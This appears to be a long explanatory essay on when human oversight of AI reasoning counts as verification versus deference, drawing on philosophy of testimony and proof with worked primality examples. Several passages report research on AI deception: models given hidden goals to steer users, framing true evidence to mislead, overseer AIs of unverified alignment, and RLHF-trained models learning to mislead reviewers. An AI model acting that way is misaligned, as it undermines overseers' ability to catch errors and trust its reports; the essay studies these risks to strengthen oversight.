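# When human oversight of AI reasoning is verification and when it is deference

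## What separates checking an AI's argument from taking its word?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is the practice of having people decide whether to accept, correct or stop what an AI system produces. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and coding agents, can give several pages of argument along with an answer. The overseer can check that argument or take the AI's word for its conclusion. The two look much alike to an observer, since either way she reads something and approves it. Philosophers have long studied the difference under the headings of proof and testimony, and computer scientists have had a mathematical version of it since the 1980s.

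### Arguments, testimony and deference

An argument offers statements, called premises, as evidence for another statement, the conclusion. Stanford University's teaching page *Validity and Invalidity, Soundness and Unsoundness* distinguishes deductive arguments, which are meant to guarantee their conclusions, from inductive ones, which are meant only to give some grounds for them. Much of what AI systems argue is inductive, such as "the program passed its tests, so it probably works." But deductive arguments are easier to understand, and the standard vocabulary applies to them.

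A deductive argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. It is sound if it is valid and all its premises are true. For example, the argument "Every odd number is prime; 8,051 is odd; so 8,051 is prime" is valid, because the conclusion would have to be true if both premises were. (A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself.) The argument is not sound, because many odd numbers, such as 9, are not prime.

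Neither definition mentions a person. An argument can be sound without anyone knowing it, so the philosopher George Mavrodes distinguished a sound argument from one that proves something to a particular person. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* also notes that a bad argument can have a true conclusion. An overseer who finds a flaw in an AI's argument has therefore learned that the argument does not support the claim, but the claim may still be true.

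Philosophers use "testimony" to mean another's assertion, used as a reason to believe the thing asserted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* calls this learning from a speaker's say-so. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* contrasts it with deduction, where someone who believes one thing, and believes that it entails another, concludes the other for herself. The same article quotes the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, for whom believing testimony meant relying on a person's authority. Whether a machine has authority in Reid's sense is debatable, but the article allows for a testifier that is "a reliable robot lacking freedom", and what follows assumes no more than that.

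An overseer can learn something from an AI's words without treating them as testimony. The survey article *Testimonial knowledge* gives an example adapted from the philosopher Robert Audi. Someone sings "I have a soprano voice" in a soprano voice, and a listener comes to believe it from the sound alone. The singer's words caused the belief, but the listener has not taken the singer's word for it.

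Deference is accepting a conclusion because the AI asserts it, or because one thinks the AI reliable. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), a paper on how a model's visible reasoning affects the people who read it, similarly describes deference as relying on another entity because one perceives it as more capable than oneself. Verification is harder to define, but a working definition is accepting an argument on grounds that do not rest on the AI's word, by a procedure that would probably have exposed a bad argument. The procedure matters because people can read an argument attentively and in good faith, yet in a way that would have led them to accept nearly any argument. It is unclear whether this definition holds for machine-checked proofs, random spot checks or debates between AIs, where the overseer may never see most of the argument.

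### Three people accept that 8,051 is not prime

Suppose an AI system tells three overseers that 8,051 is not prime.

An AI tells Ruth that 8,051 is not prime and gives her two factors, 83 and 97. She checks by multiplying them. 83 times 100 is 8,300, and subtracting 83 times 3, which is 249, leaves 8,051. This takes her half a minute. She depended on the AI to find the factors, which is usually far more work than multiplying them. But she believes the claim because she did the multiplication herself, and she would still have that reason if she learned tomorrow that the system gives false answers half the time.

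Omar receives only the verdict, and he believes it because the system has been right about arithmetic before. This is deference, though it may be sensible.

Ines receives a longer argument. It opens with Fermat's little theorem, which she learned to prove at university: if a number *n* is prime and does not divide *a*, then *a* raised to the power *n* − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*. It then uses a lemma, or intermediate result, that 2 raised to the power 8,050 leaves a remainder of 2,274 when divided by 8,051. This remainder is not 1, so 8,051 is not prime. Ines sees why each step follows, but she takes the remainder from the AI instead of computing it, which would take about a dozen rounds of squaring and dividing by hand.

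All three say yes, and all three are right. The argument Ines was given is also sound, because the remainder really is 2,274. But their reasons for saying yes differ, and the difference would show if the number were instead 8,053, which is prime, and the AI falsely claimed that it was not.

Ruth would catch the false claim, because no two whole numbers above 1 multiply to 8,053, so her multiplication will come out wrong whatever pair the AI supplies. Omar would accept the false claim as readily as he accepted the true one. Ines could be fooled too. The true remainder for 8,053 is 1, but if the AI states a different number, every step she checks will still pass. Her reading protects her against an invalid inference but not a false lemma. She has verified only that the number is not prime if the remainder is as stated. She has deferred to the AI on the remainder itself, and may well not have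 noticed, because following an argument of that kind feels like checking all of it.

Now suppose the AI makes the true claim that 8,053 is prime. It has no pair of factors to show the overseer. The schoolbook way to check the claim is trial division, which works because a number that is not prime must have a prime factor no larger than its square root. The square root of 8,053 is just under 90, and there are 24 primes below 90, so the overseer has to divide 8,053 by each one and confirm that there is a remainder. The AI can help by writing out the results (8,053 is 89 times 90, plus 43), which turns each division into an easier multiplication, but the overseer still has 24 lines to check. Mathematicians have compact certificates of primality, but checking one takes more theory than long division does.

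How much an overseer can verify depends on what the AI can give her to check, as well as on how hard the question was to answer. If the AI tells her that 8,051 is not prime because it equals 83 times 97, she can confirm this with one multiplication. To confirm that 8,053 is prime, she would have to divide it by each of the 24 primes up to 89, so if she has only a minute, she will take that claim on trust.

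Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, draws the line somewhat differently, by the kind of claim. He argues that anyone can inspect a mathematical proof or an openly documented experiment, so the source adds nothing that inspection cannot provide. When nobody can inspect a claim, the speaker's identity counts as evidence. This seems right about when someone could ignore the source, but it doesn't show whether they did. Omar took "8,051 is not prime" on testimony, even though it is about as open to inspection as a claim can get. Sorting claims may be enough for Loi's subject, which is how AI systems should weigh what people tell them, but not for an overseer, because what matters there is what she did with the claim.

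### Deference can be more accurate

Checking by hand, as Ruth does, doesn't necessarily get more answers right. Suppose an overseer checks 8,053 by hand, which takes 24 divisions, and makes a mistake in one division out of every hundred. The chance that she gets through all 24 without a mistake is 0.99 to the 24th power, or about 79%, so roughly one attempt in five contains a mistake. If the AI errs on such questions one time in a thousand, and she only wants to be right as often as possible, she should accept its answer instead of checking by hand.

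Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, describes the general form of this reasoning as the "track-record" argument, which he credits to the philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski. If an authority reliably outperforms you, mixing your own judgement into its verdicts is likely to make you less accurate. Lange does not think an AI's output should entirely replace people's own reasons, but he grants that the argument has great appeal, and in narrow domains with a long record it is hard to fault. The distinction between verifying and deferring is therefore about why an overseer accepts a conclusion, not which method is more accurate, and an overseer who defers has not necessarily done anything wrong.

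The difference between Omar and Ruth matters when the AI is wrong. Omar is right 999 times in 1,000 because the AI is, and he is always wrong in the remaining case because nothing in his procedure responds to the error. Ruth's chance of accepting a false claim depends on her own multiplication, so it doesn't change if the developer retrains the model or someone asks it a question unlike the ones its track record is based on. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) counts a check as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model answers. On this account, asking the model for clarification may help the overseer decide what to check next, but the reply adds nothing to the case for accepting the claim.

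Lange adds that someone who defers to an AI gets little warning when it is wrong. Human experts who are out of their depth tend to hesitate, contradict themselves or depart from the methods of their field, and a layperson can sometimes notice. Lange argues that AI systems lack such signs of failure, though he is thinking largely of opaque systems that return only an output. Current language models often write text that reads like hesitation, which may or may not coincide with their actual errors.

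Taking an AI's word is riskier when its errors are not accidents. An error rate of one in a thousand is reassuring if the errors fall at random, but much less so if the system errs exactly where the error serves some purpose. *LLM Wardens* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers give a model a hidden goal, such as getting the user to choose a particular candidate or grant access to a file system, and instruct it to pursue that goal in conversation while staying in character. A separate model, the warden, can advise the user but cannot block the messages. The paper focuses on people who rely on an AI in fields where they lack expert knowledge. Deferring is most tempting in those fields, and the AI's good record at arithmetic does not protect the user there.

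Checking does not remove this danger entirely. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that an overseer can verify a true proposition and still accept the interpretation the AI chose for her, because the framing of truthful evidence affects how people interpret it. Ruth knows from her multiplication that 8,051 is not prime, but if the AI raised the subject to suggest that an encryption key is unsafe, she has not checked that suggestion.

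### Why the question is pressing now

AI systems now produce arguments that their overseers could not have produced. Zhang and colleagues mention many-step derivations and audits of long schedules. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of training a language model to work out, from hundreds of pages of company records, which laws the company has broken. The model outputs only a yes or no for each law. To check those answers, a human expert would have to read all the records carefully, and the developers would get one training example from that work.

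Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of how a weaker party can supervise a stronger one. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two definitions of it. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues described the problem as making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight in training. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues described it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The 2016 definition fits the example of 8,053, where the overseer could do every division but doesn't have time. Under the 2022 definition, she may be unable to judge the steps even with unlimited time.

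Researchers hope to find a way for people to check AI answers to hard questions as Ruth checked the factors 83 and 97. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, an oversight mechanism has to stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning she is assessing. Ruth's check met this requirement on a small scale, since she could confirm the factors without being able to find them.

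One shortcut is to have another AI check the argument. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes scalable oversight as research into techniques by which less capable systems might oversee more capable ones. It names as a core gap that nobody has verified the alignment of the overseer AIs, that is, whether they pursue the aims their developers intend. An overseer who accepts an argument because a second model approved it has so far only shifted her deference to that model. She needs further reason to think that it would have caught a bad argument and reported it. As of October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports progress on scalable oversight in limited settings, but no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such protocols in production.

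## Why can a sound argument prove nothing to the person who hears it?

Ines received a sound argument that 8,051 is not prime, but she had to rely on the AI for one premise, the remainder. George Mavrodes described this kind of situation in *Belief in God* (1970). He claimed that proofs are relative to persons, so the same argument, with the same true premises, can prove its conclusion to one person and not to another. Mavrodes and the philosophers who answered him mostly wrote about arguments for the existence of God, so several of the examples below are theological, but they don't depend on whether God exists.

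### Sound, cogent and convincing

Mavrodes began with the words people apply to statements. Wainwright (2012) explains in *Assessing Ontological Arguments* that "true" and "false" have no psychological content, so a statement can't be true for one person and false for another. "Believed" and "doubted" describe someone's state of mind, so one person may believe what another doubts. Knowledge involves both truth and belief, since a person knows a statement only if it is true and she believes it. Two people can therefore consider the same true statement when only one of them knows it.

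Mavrodes placed two further grades above soundness, and Wainwright gives his conditions for them:

- An argument is cogent for a person if it is sound and she knows that it is sound.
- It is convincing for her if it is cogent for her and she knows each premise without having to infer it from the conclusion, or from anything else that she knows only by inference from the conclusion.

An argument must be sound to be "convincing" in Mavrodes's technical sense, so an unsound argument that wins someone over is not convincing for her. Cox (1978), in *On Extending Mavrodes' Analysis of the Logic of Religious Belief*, credits Mavrodes with showing that the formal notion of soundness has only limited application to proving things.

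The extra condition for a convincing argument rules out arguing in a circle. Suppose an accountant sees from a firm's bank statements that it is insolvent, and infers that its published accounts are wrong to show it as solvent. She could then argue that the accounts show the firm as solvent, that they are wrong about this, and that the firm is therefore insolvent. She knows this argument is sound, so it is cogent for her. But she inferred the second premise from the conclusion, so it is not convincing for her. It could be convincing for a colleague who heard the bookkeeper confess to falsifying the accounts.

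Wainwright, in *Reason, Revelation, and Devotion*, gives a simpler case, which he calls trivial. Mary and John hear the same valid, non-circular argument with true premises. Only Mary knows that the premises are true, so she can learn something from the argument and John can't. Suppose, for example, the argument is that every change to a company's payment software needs a security review, last night's change altered that software, and so that change needed a review. Mary wrote the rule and has read the change. John knows the rule but has not seen the change. He can follow the argument, but he would be right not to accept its conclusion yet.

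Wainwright attributes differences in what people know to their education and training, where and when they live, and private information, such as a confession that a culprit made to only one person. He thinks people's purposes and temperaments also affect how they assess arguments about ethics and religion. For an overseer, training and information matter most, because the AI may use mathematics she never learned or may have processed records she has never opened.

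Philosophers have traditionally wanted arguments that every rational person ought to accept, which Wainwright calls "probative". He concedes that whether people ought to accept an argument depends less obviously on the person than whether they do accept it. But he also says that a person ought to believe what anyone in her situation ought to believe. John is not in Mary's situation, so this standard doesn't make his caution a mistake.

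### Oppy's argument from 2+2=4

Nelson (1996), in *Who are the best judges of theistic arguments?*, held that the best judge of an argument for God is an able philosopher with no stake in whether it is sound. He thought that theists qualified if their belief in God did not rest on any argument. Graham Oppy (1998) replied in *Judging Theistic Arguments* with this argument: if 2+2=4, then God exists; 2+2=4; therefore, God exists.

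The argument is valid. Whether it is sound depends on its opening "if … then" statement, or conditional. In classical logic, which Oppy stipulates, a conditional is false only when its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false. Here the "if" part is certainly true, so the conditional is true, and the argument sound, exactly when God exists. A theist therefore can't be indifferent to whether the argument is sound.

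Yet the argument seems to prove nothing, because someone who doubts that God exists has just as much reason to doubt the conditional. Mavrodes's rule against circles seems to explain why. The obvious way to know the conditional is to infer it from prior knowledge that God exists, and in that case the argument is cogent but not convincing.

Oppy answers that someone could learn the conditional from a reliable informant. She could then combine it with 2+2=4 and infer that God exists, without having inferred the conditional from that conclusion. He adds that theists can hardly deny that people gain knowledge from testimony, since much religious knowledge is supposed to come that way. So the argument meets Mavrodes's conditions after all.

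Oppy used a looser version of those conditions, which he took from Nelson. It requires that the premises be known to be true and that it be possible to know them independently of the conclusion, but neither condition specifies a particular person. Oppy even remarks that an omniscient God would know the premises. Mavrodes's wording requires the listener herself to know them, so a possible informant is not enough. But if a reliable informant has actually told her the conditional, and she knows it as a result, then the argument is convincing for her under Mavrodes's wording too. The informant probably derived the conditional from his own belief in God, but Mavrodes's condition excludes only the listener's inferences from the conclusion.

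Lecture notes for the University of Oxford's *Introduction to the Philosophy of Religion* contain a different test, which handles the example better. An argument for God is good if its soundness is more obvious than God's existence. Oppy's argument fails this test for anyone who understands its conditional, because they can see that the conditional is exactly as doubtful as the conclusion. But "more obvious" is vague, and an argument's soundness may seem more obvious than it is when its premises come from a trusted source.

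### When the AI supplies the premises

The same kind of argument can be made in arithmetic. Suppose Omar has only the AI's verdict that 8,051 is not prime. The AI then tells him that if 2+2=4, then 8,051 is not prime, that 2+2=4, and that 8,051 is therefore not prime. He believes the conditional because the AI is usually right about arithmetic, and he knows that 2+2=4 and can see that the conclusion follows. If the AI's word can give him knowledge, the argument is convincing for him in Mavrodes's sense. But he is no better off than he was with the verdict alone. If the AI falsely claimed that 8,053 was not prime, it could offer the same argument with the number changed, and he would accept that too.

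Any true conclusion, not just one about prime numbers, follows from a conditional of this kind plus some truth that the overseer already knows. So if overseers can accept premises on an AI's word, nearly any sound argument it gives can count as convincing for those who can follow the steps.

An overseer would notice an argument this silly. She might not notice the same problem in a ten-page argument with forty premises, where the conclusion depends mostly on one premise that comes only from the AI. Ines was in roughly this position. She could prove the theorem herself, so the remainder was the only premise in question. Her argument is still much better than Omar's, because someone can find the remainder by squaring and dividing, without knowing whether 8,051 is prime, and for that person the argument is a real proof. The only way to learn Omar's conditional, apart from taking someone's word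 for it, is to find out first whether 8,051 is prime.

An overseer can therefore verify a conclusion through an argument only if she knows the premises independently of both the conclusion and the speaker. She needs the same independence for the steps between them. Mavrodes requires her to know that the argument is valid, and if the AI writes that a step "follows by a standard result", she may be taking that on trust too. An independent ground is a reason to accept a premise or step that she would still have if she gave the AI's word no weight. A textbook or a colleague can provide one, but she then has to decide which experts to believe, a problem the philosopher Alvin Goldman studied.

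Philosophers of testimony have drawn a similar distinction from the speaker's side. Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as inviting to trust*, says that a speaker can give a listener reason to believe something either by changing the listener's evidence or by inviting her trust. Moran, in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, likewise distinguishes believing a speaker from believing a statement. People normally offer arguments as evidence, so that the listener doesn't have to trust the speaker. But an AI's argument usually mixes claims the overseer can confirm with claims she can only trust, and the two look the same on the page. Hinchman's account involves a speaker with intentions, which may not fit a language model, but the overseer still has different reasons for believing the two kinds of claim.

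In *Prospects for Successful Proofs of Theism or Atheism*, Oppy imagines two well-informed people who know that they disagree about God. If one of them merely asserts her conclusion, or argues from premises that the other's side is known to reject, she gives him no reason to change his mind. Even a premise he has never considered may look suspicious to him once he sees what it supports. For Oppy, the interesting case is the one in which the listener already accepts all the premises but hasn't noticed what follows from them. He then has a problem even if the speaker doesn't believe the premises herself.

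An overseer can ask what would be left of an argument if the AI had generated it at random. Ruth would lose nothing, because 83 times 97 is 8,051 whoever wrote it down. Ines would lose the part she had not checked, and Omar would lose everything. Unlike the people Oppy describes, the overseer usually has no standing disagreement with the AI, and its assertions may be good evidence. Oppy thinks that people rightly rely on others who are smarter or have better evidence. Asking what would be left only separates what the overseer has checked from what she has accepted on trust.

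### Soundness, persuasion and knowledge

Cozzo (2017) finds a contrast in Plato's dialogue *Gorgias* between an orator's speeches, which produce conviction without knowledge, and arguments in arithmetic and geometry, which produce both.

An argument with a false premise can persuade a careful person without giving her any new knowledge. If the AI gives Ines the wrong remainder for 8,053, say 5, she can reason correctly from it to the false conclusion that the number is not prime.

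Even a good argument can persuade someone without giving them knowledge. Pérez Otero (2024), in *Propuestas para caracterizar la noción de razonamiento convincente*, imagines presenting a valid argument to a brother-in-law with a neurological condition. The rhyme of the premises relaxes him so much that he will accept any conclusion offered. Pérez Otero allows that the argument might be good, but the man does not accept it on its merits. Polished prose might have a similar but milder effect on a tired overseer.

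Conversely, a person can be right not to be persuaded by a sound argument. Suppose Ines remembers that the AI got a similar remainder wrong last week. The argument about 8,051 is still sound, and she can still see that its conclusion follows, but she would be sensible to work out the remainder before accepting the conclusion. Until she does, she lacks a reason to believe one of the premises, even though an observer who knew the answer could tell that the argument was correct.

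A person can also judge arguments correctly without following them. In *Judging Theistic Arguments*, Oppy describes someone who knows that there is no God and, on that basis alone, judges every argument for God unconvincing. Since no sound argument has a false conclusion, this person is always right. Similarly, an overseer who has already checked that none of the 24 primes up to 89 divides 8,053 can reject every argument that 8,053 is not prime without reading any of them. Her verdicts are well founded, but they are not evidence that she could find the faulty premise or judge arguments about a number she hadn't already checked.

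### Does an argument's force depend on what the listener believes?

Oppy objects to making truth so central, because whether someone ought to find an argument convincing depends on what else she believes, and how firmly. Anyone who is sure that a valid argument's conclusion is false can reject one of its premises instead. If the overseer who has done the 24 divisions hears that 2 raised to the power 8,052 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 8,053, she should conclude that the remainder is wrong. Ines, who has not done the divisions, may reasonably conclude from the same remainder that 8,053 is not prime.

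Reichenbach (2022), in *Are Cosmological Arguments Good Arguments?*, reports Oppy's later, stronger view that the proper function of arguments is to bring about reasonable changes of belief, and that soundness is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. To show that it is not sufficient, Oppy gives this argument: either 2+2=5 or God exists; 2+2 does not equal 5; therefore God exists. The argument is sound if God exists, but it would persuade nobody. Soundness is not necessary either, he says, because an unsound argument might persuade even a rational person.

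This is a serious objection, because a listener can judge whether a premise is true only by her own reasons for believing it. Ines has the same kind of reason for accepting the true remainder for 8,051 as she has for accepting the false one for 8,053.

Reichenbach replies that Oppy confuses what makes an argument good with one of the things arguments are used for. Anselm, for example, wrote his argument for God to understand what he already believed. For Reichenbach, a good deductive argument must be sound, and the person it is good for must have good reason to believe it is. It must also extend her knowledge, or bring what Mavrodes called "some genuine cognitive advance", so the premises must be easier to know than the conclusion, and she must not have inferred them from it. Reichenbach agrees with Oppy that arguments are relative to persons, but an argument with a false premise does not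 become good by persuading someone, since nobody can know something false.

Reichenbach's standard is the better one for oversight. People want an overseer to stop false claims, and if an argument counted as good whenever it persuaded a reasonable listener, some of the overseer's worst failures would count as successes. Dropping the truth requirement also wouldn't solve the problem with testimony. Oppy says the argument from 2+2=4 could persuade a reasonable person only in very special circumstances, but an overseer who treats the AI as a reliable informant is in those circumstances.

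Oppy is still right that the overseer can't apply the truth requirement directly. In practice she can only look for better grounds for the premises. Oppy and Reichenbach disagree about how to classify added support for a disputed premise. Oppy regards it as a new argument and a tacit admission that the old one failed, while Reichenbach thinks the original argument has turned out to be more complex. Whichever view is right, the overseer needs to know whether the added support ultimately rests on something she can confirm.

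Suppose Ines asks the AI to support its claim about the remainder for 8,051. If it answers that it used a reliable calculator, she has one more assertion to trust. But it could instead write out the working, starting from 2 to the 15th power, which is 32,768, or 4 times 8,051 plus 564. Nine rounds of squaring the previous remainder, and doubling the result where needed, lead to 2 to the power 8,050. In the last round, the AI squares 460 to get 211,600, which is 26 times 8,051 plus 2,274. Ines can check every line by multiplying, much as Ruth did, and the argument then convinces her without her having to trust the AI. If she asked for the same working for the false remainder at 8,053, at least one line would have to be wrong.

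## How much of an argument can an overseer take on trust and still have checked it?

Even after checking every line of the AI's working for the remainder, Ines still takes some things on trust. She relies on her memory or a textbook for Fermat's little theorem, which she proved years ago, and she may well have used a calculator for the squaring. If all such reliance counted as deference, almost nobody would verify anything.

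### Relying on other people

The philosopher John Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, listed things he believed without having the evidence himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor. He had good reasons to think that other people had good reasons to believe these things. A layperson may be unable to do the relevant research, or even to understand it. Hardwig thought such beliefs were still rational, since otherwise people would become less rational as their culture learned more. But he didn't count the layperson's reasons as evidence for the claim. The case that smoking causes cancer gets no stronger when one more person learns that doctors have evidence for it, and a chain of people relying on each other has to end with someone who has that evidence.

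Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups then searched millions of pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

Hardwig reduced such cases to a chain of five people:

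- A knows *m*.
- B knows *n*.
- C knows that A knows *m*, and that if *m* is true, so is *o*.
- D knows that B knows *n*, that C knows *o*, and that if *n* and *o* are true, so is *p*.
- E knows that D knows *p*.

Nobody here has all the evidence for *p*. Hardwig concluded that either people can know things "vicariously", without having the evidence, or only the group as a whole knows *p*.

How much an overseer has verified depends on where the premises she takes on trust came from. Suppose D is checking an AI's argument for *p*. She has worked out that *p* follows from *n* and *o*, and she relies on B and C for those two premises. If B and C are scientists with evidence of their own, she would still have reasons to believe *p* even if she gave the AI's word no weight, so she has verified *p* in the working sense. If *n* and *o* came from the AI, she has verified only the last step. Much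 the same is true if B and C got *n* and *o* from the AI, which she might not know.

An overseer can take a lot on trust from textbooks, colleagues and instruments and still verify a conclusion, as long as no step the conclusion depends on requires trusting the AI.

### Two ways to learn from an argument

Hardwig came to describe a layperson's trust in experts as blind. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought this too pessimistic. He imagined a novice who hears two experts disagree and has no time to become an expert herself. She might consider five kinds of evidence: their arguments, their credentials and the opinions of people qualified to rate them, their interests and biases, their track records, and how many other experts agree with each.

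Goldman thought a novice could learn from competing experts' arguments in two ways. In direct argumentative justification, she becomes justified in believing a conclusion by becoming justified in believing the premises and that they strongly support it. In indirect argumentative justification, she infers, from the way one expert argues, that he is the better expert, and then that his conclusion is probably right. For example, he may have a rebuttal for every piece of evidence his opponent offers, while his opponent never manages to rebut his evidence. The novice can notice this even if she can't judge any of the rebuttals, and superior expertise may be the best explanation for it.

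Goldman answered Hardwig that a novice may lack the expert's reasons for a conclusion but have her own reasons for thinking the expert's reasons are good. That seems right, and it makes her trust less blind. But an overseer with only this indirect justification still accepts the conclusion because she thinks the AI is reliable, so she is deferring. If she has watched the AI answer objections, she has better evidence for deferring than Omar had.

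Direct justification is hard to get because much of an expert's argument is what Goldman called esoteric. An esoteric statement belongs to the field of expertise, and the novice can't tell from her own knowledge whether it is true. She may not understand it, or she may understand it but be unable to assess it, as with Ines and the remainder. An exoteric statement lies outside the field, and the novice may be able to find out whether it is true.

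Whether a statement is esoteric depends on the hearer's position. Goldman's example is a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. In 2000 most people could only have guessed whether it was true, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to see. He used this to explain how novices can check an expert's track record. It also means that an AI can sometimes turn an esoteric statement into one the overseer can assess. The remainder of 2,274 was esoteric for Ines until the AI wrote out the nine rounds of squaring.

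Goldman allowed that quick, smooth answers might show that someone has already thought through the objections, but he considered them weak evidence, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them too. They are even weaker evidence from a language model, which can produce fluent prose within seconds whether or not its answer is right. Readers may be impressed anyway. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, something that merely looks like an explanation, even with random content, can make people trust an AI's output. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) describes a test in which 25 AI researchers compared persuasive messages. They should have known better than most how easily a model produces calculations, yet their feedback was that visible calculations lent "a sense of authority" even when readers had not fully verified them.

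### One unchecked step

Suppose an AI argues that a company underpaid an employee, from four premises:

1. The law requires overtime pay beyond 40 hours a week, unless the job is exempt.
2. The employee's timesheet shows that she worked 46 hours.
3. Her payslip shows the ordinary rate for all 46.
4. Her job is not exempt.

The overseer looks up the law and reads the timesheet and the payslip. The fourth premise depends on how courts have interpreted the exemptions, so she takes the AI's word for it.

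Like Ines with the remainder, she has verified only that the company underpaid the employee if the job is not exempt. Checking three of the four premises doesn't make the conclusion three-quarters verified, because if the job is exempt, the company owes no overtime, whatever hours are on the timesheet. Her acceptance of the conclusion is only as independent of the AI as her acceptance of the premise she checked least. Her work was still useful, because she now has one question for an employment lawyer instead of a whole case. Hardwig thinks everyone must rely on someone, and if the lawyer confirms the fourth premise, she will be relying on the lawyer rather than the AI.

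This applies only to steps that the conclusion needs. Someone who has multiplied 83 by 97 can ignore a gap in a separate argument from Fermat's theorem, because either argument is enough on its own. In an inductive argument, losing one premise may only weaken the support for the conclusion, not remove it.

A long argument can easily contain an error even if the AI is usually right. Suppose an argument has 200 necessary steps, and each has an independent 99% chance of being right. The chance that all of them are right is 0.99 to the 200th power, or about 13%. On average, two steps will be wrong. For the whole argument to have a 95% chance of being right, the AI could make only about one error in every 3,900 steps.

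Checking some of the steps helps. Suppose an argument has 200 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being correct. If the overseer checks 100 of them without making a mistake, the chance that the other 100 are all correct is about 37%. If she checks 190, the chance that the last ten are all correct is about 90%.

The 13% is the chance that every step is right, not the chance that the conclusion is true, since a faulty argument can have a true conclusion. That figure depends on the errors being independent. If one misread definition tends to spoil many steps at once, the errors will cluster in fewer arguments, and the chance that an argument has none could be as high as 99%.

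The figures for partial checking assume that errors are no more likely in the steps the overseer skips than in the steps she checks. If something has made errors more likely in the skipped steps, she might learn very little about those ten by checking the other 190.

### When the expert may want to mislead

Goldman included interests and biases in his list because they can distort what even sincere experts say. He cited a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

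Guerrero argues in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts* that philosophers have underestimated this problem. He describes what he calls strategic expertise contexts, in which one party knows much less than the other because the other is an expert, and both are aware of the gap. Their interests are also not fully aligned, which gives the less informed party at least some reason not to trust the expert completely. Patients are often in this position with doctors, and so are car owners with mechanics.

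Some philosophers, including Tyler Burge, hold that people may accept what others tell them unless they have a stronger reason not to. Guerrero denies that this default applies in strategic expertise contexts. He also doubts that a listener can gain knowledge in these contexts from an expert's word alone, even if the expert knows the truth and tells it. The listener could easily have met an expert who told her something false, and she would not have noticed the difference.

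Guerrero is especially doubtful about judging experts by how they argue. Because the novice can't follow the technical content, a coach can train an expert to respond confidently to every objection, even when the expert has no real answer. Guerrero also separates whether someone is an expert from whether she is saying what she believes. An AI's high scores on mathematics exams are evidence about its expertise, but they are little evidence about whether it will use that expertise to inform the overseer.

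His objections apply to indirect justification. They don't affect Ruth, because coaching can't change the product of 83 and 97. Guerrero assumes that novices can't assess an expert's claims directly, so he looks to institutions for help, such as a public database of experts' past successes and dishonesty. He also considers giving experts a stake in being right. In one story he repeats, the officials responsible for preparing a Chinese airline's computers for the year 2000 were on a flight when the year began. It is hard to think of an equivalent stake for an AI.

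### Levy's proposal to stop choosing between experts

Levy (2024) argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that Goldman's criteria fail in the cases where novices most need them. Agreement among scientists, for instance, is good evidence only if they have not deferred to each other too much, and an outsider can't tell how much deference is appropriate in a field. Philosophers call it "epistemic trespassing" when experts judge questions outside their own field. Levy thinks a novice who tries to settle a lasting dispute between experts is doing something similar, with even less to go on.

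Levy accepts that people use Goldman's criteria for choosing experts, but thinks they use them only to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts a university will trust its professors, but someone who trusts an unreliable institution can check credentials just as carefully and believe the wrong people. Levy would therefore stop advising novices on how to choose and try to change their surroundings so that experts who look trustworthy are more often trustworthy.

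This is persuasive about disputes like the one over climate change, where well-funded groups imitate the signs of expertise. It also suggests that an overseer learns less than she might think from the agreement of several AI models. Goldman had already worked out the mathematics of agreement. Suppose a model approves 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, so that its approval is nine times as likely if the claim is true. A second model goes along with the first 80% of the time, whether or not the first is right. Approval from both is still only nine times as likely if the claim is true, because the 80% appears on both sides and cancels out. If the second model instead went along with 80% of the first one's correct approvals and only 20% of its mistaken ones, the ratio would rise to 36. Two models with similar training may make many of the same mistakes, and an overseer usually can't tell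 how many. (In debate between AIs, the second model's job is to object rather than agree.)

Levy quickly dismisses direct assessment because a novice would need much of the experts' training. He concedes in a footnote that judging between given answers arguably takes less expertise than working one out. This is true of 8,051, whose factors Ruth could confirm far faster than she could have found them. An AI can also write out as much working as a particular overseer wants, which climate scientists can't do for every voter. So an overseer may be better able than Levy's novice to assess a claim directly, at least when the AI's claim has working that she can follow.

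### An AI trained to satisfy its listeners

Hardwig, Goldman, Guerrero and Levy all wrote about people. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, notes that most definitions of testimony require an intention to communicate, which current AI systems probably lack. He suggests reasoning about AI systems as if they were human testifiers wherever the resemblance is close enough. Guerrero's worry seems to apply to AI systems too, because training can give a model a tendency to win approval for wrong answers even if it has no wish to deceive.

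In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people rate a model's outputs, and developers train a second model to predict the ratings, then train the first model to get high predicted ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how this training affects reviewers. In one task, the reviewers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. They could see the passage, the model's answer and its argument for that answer.

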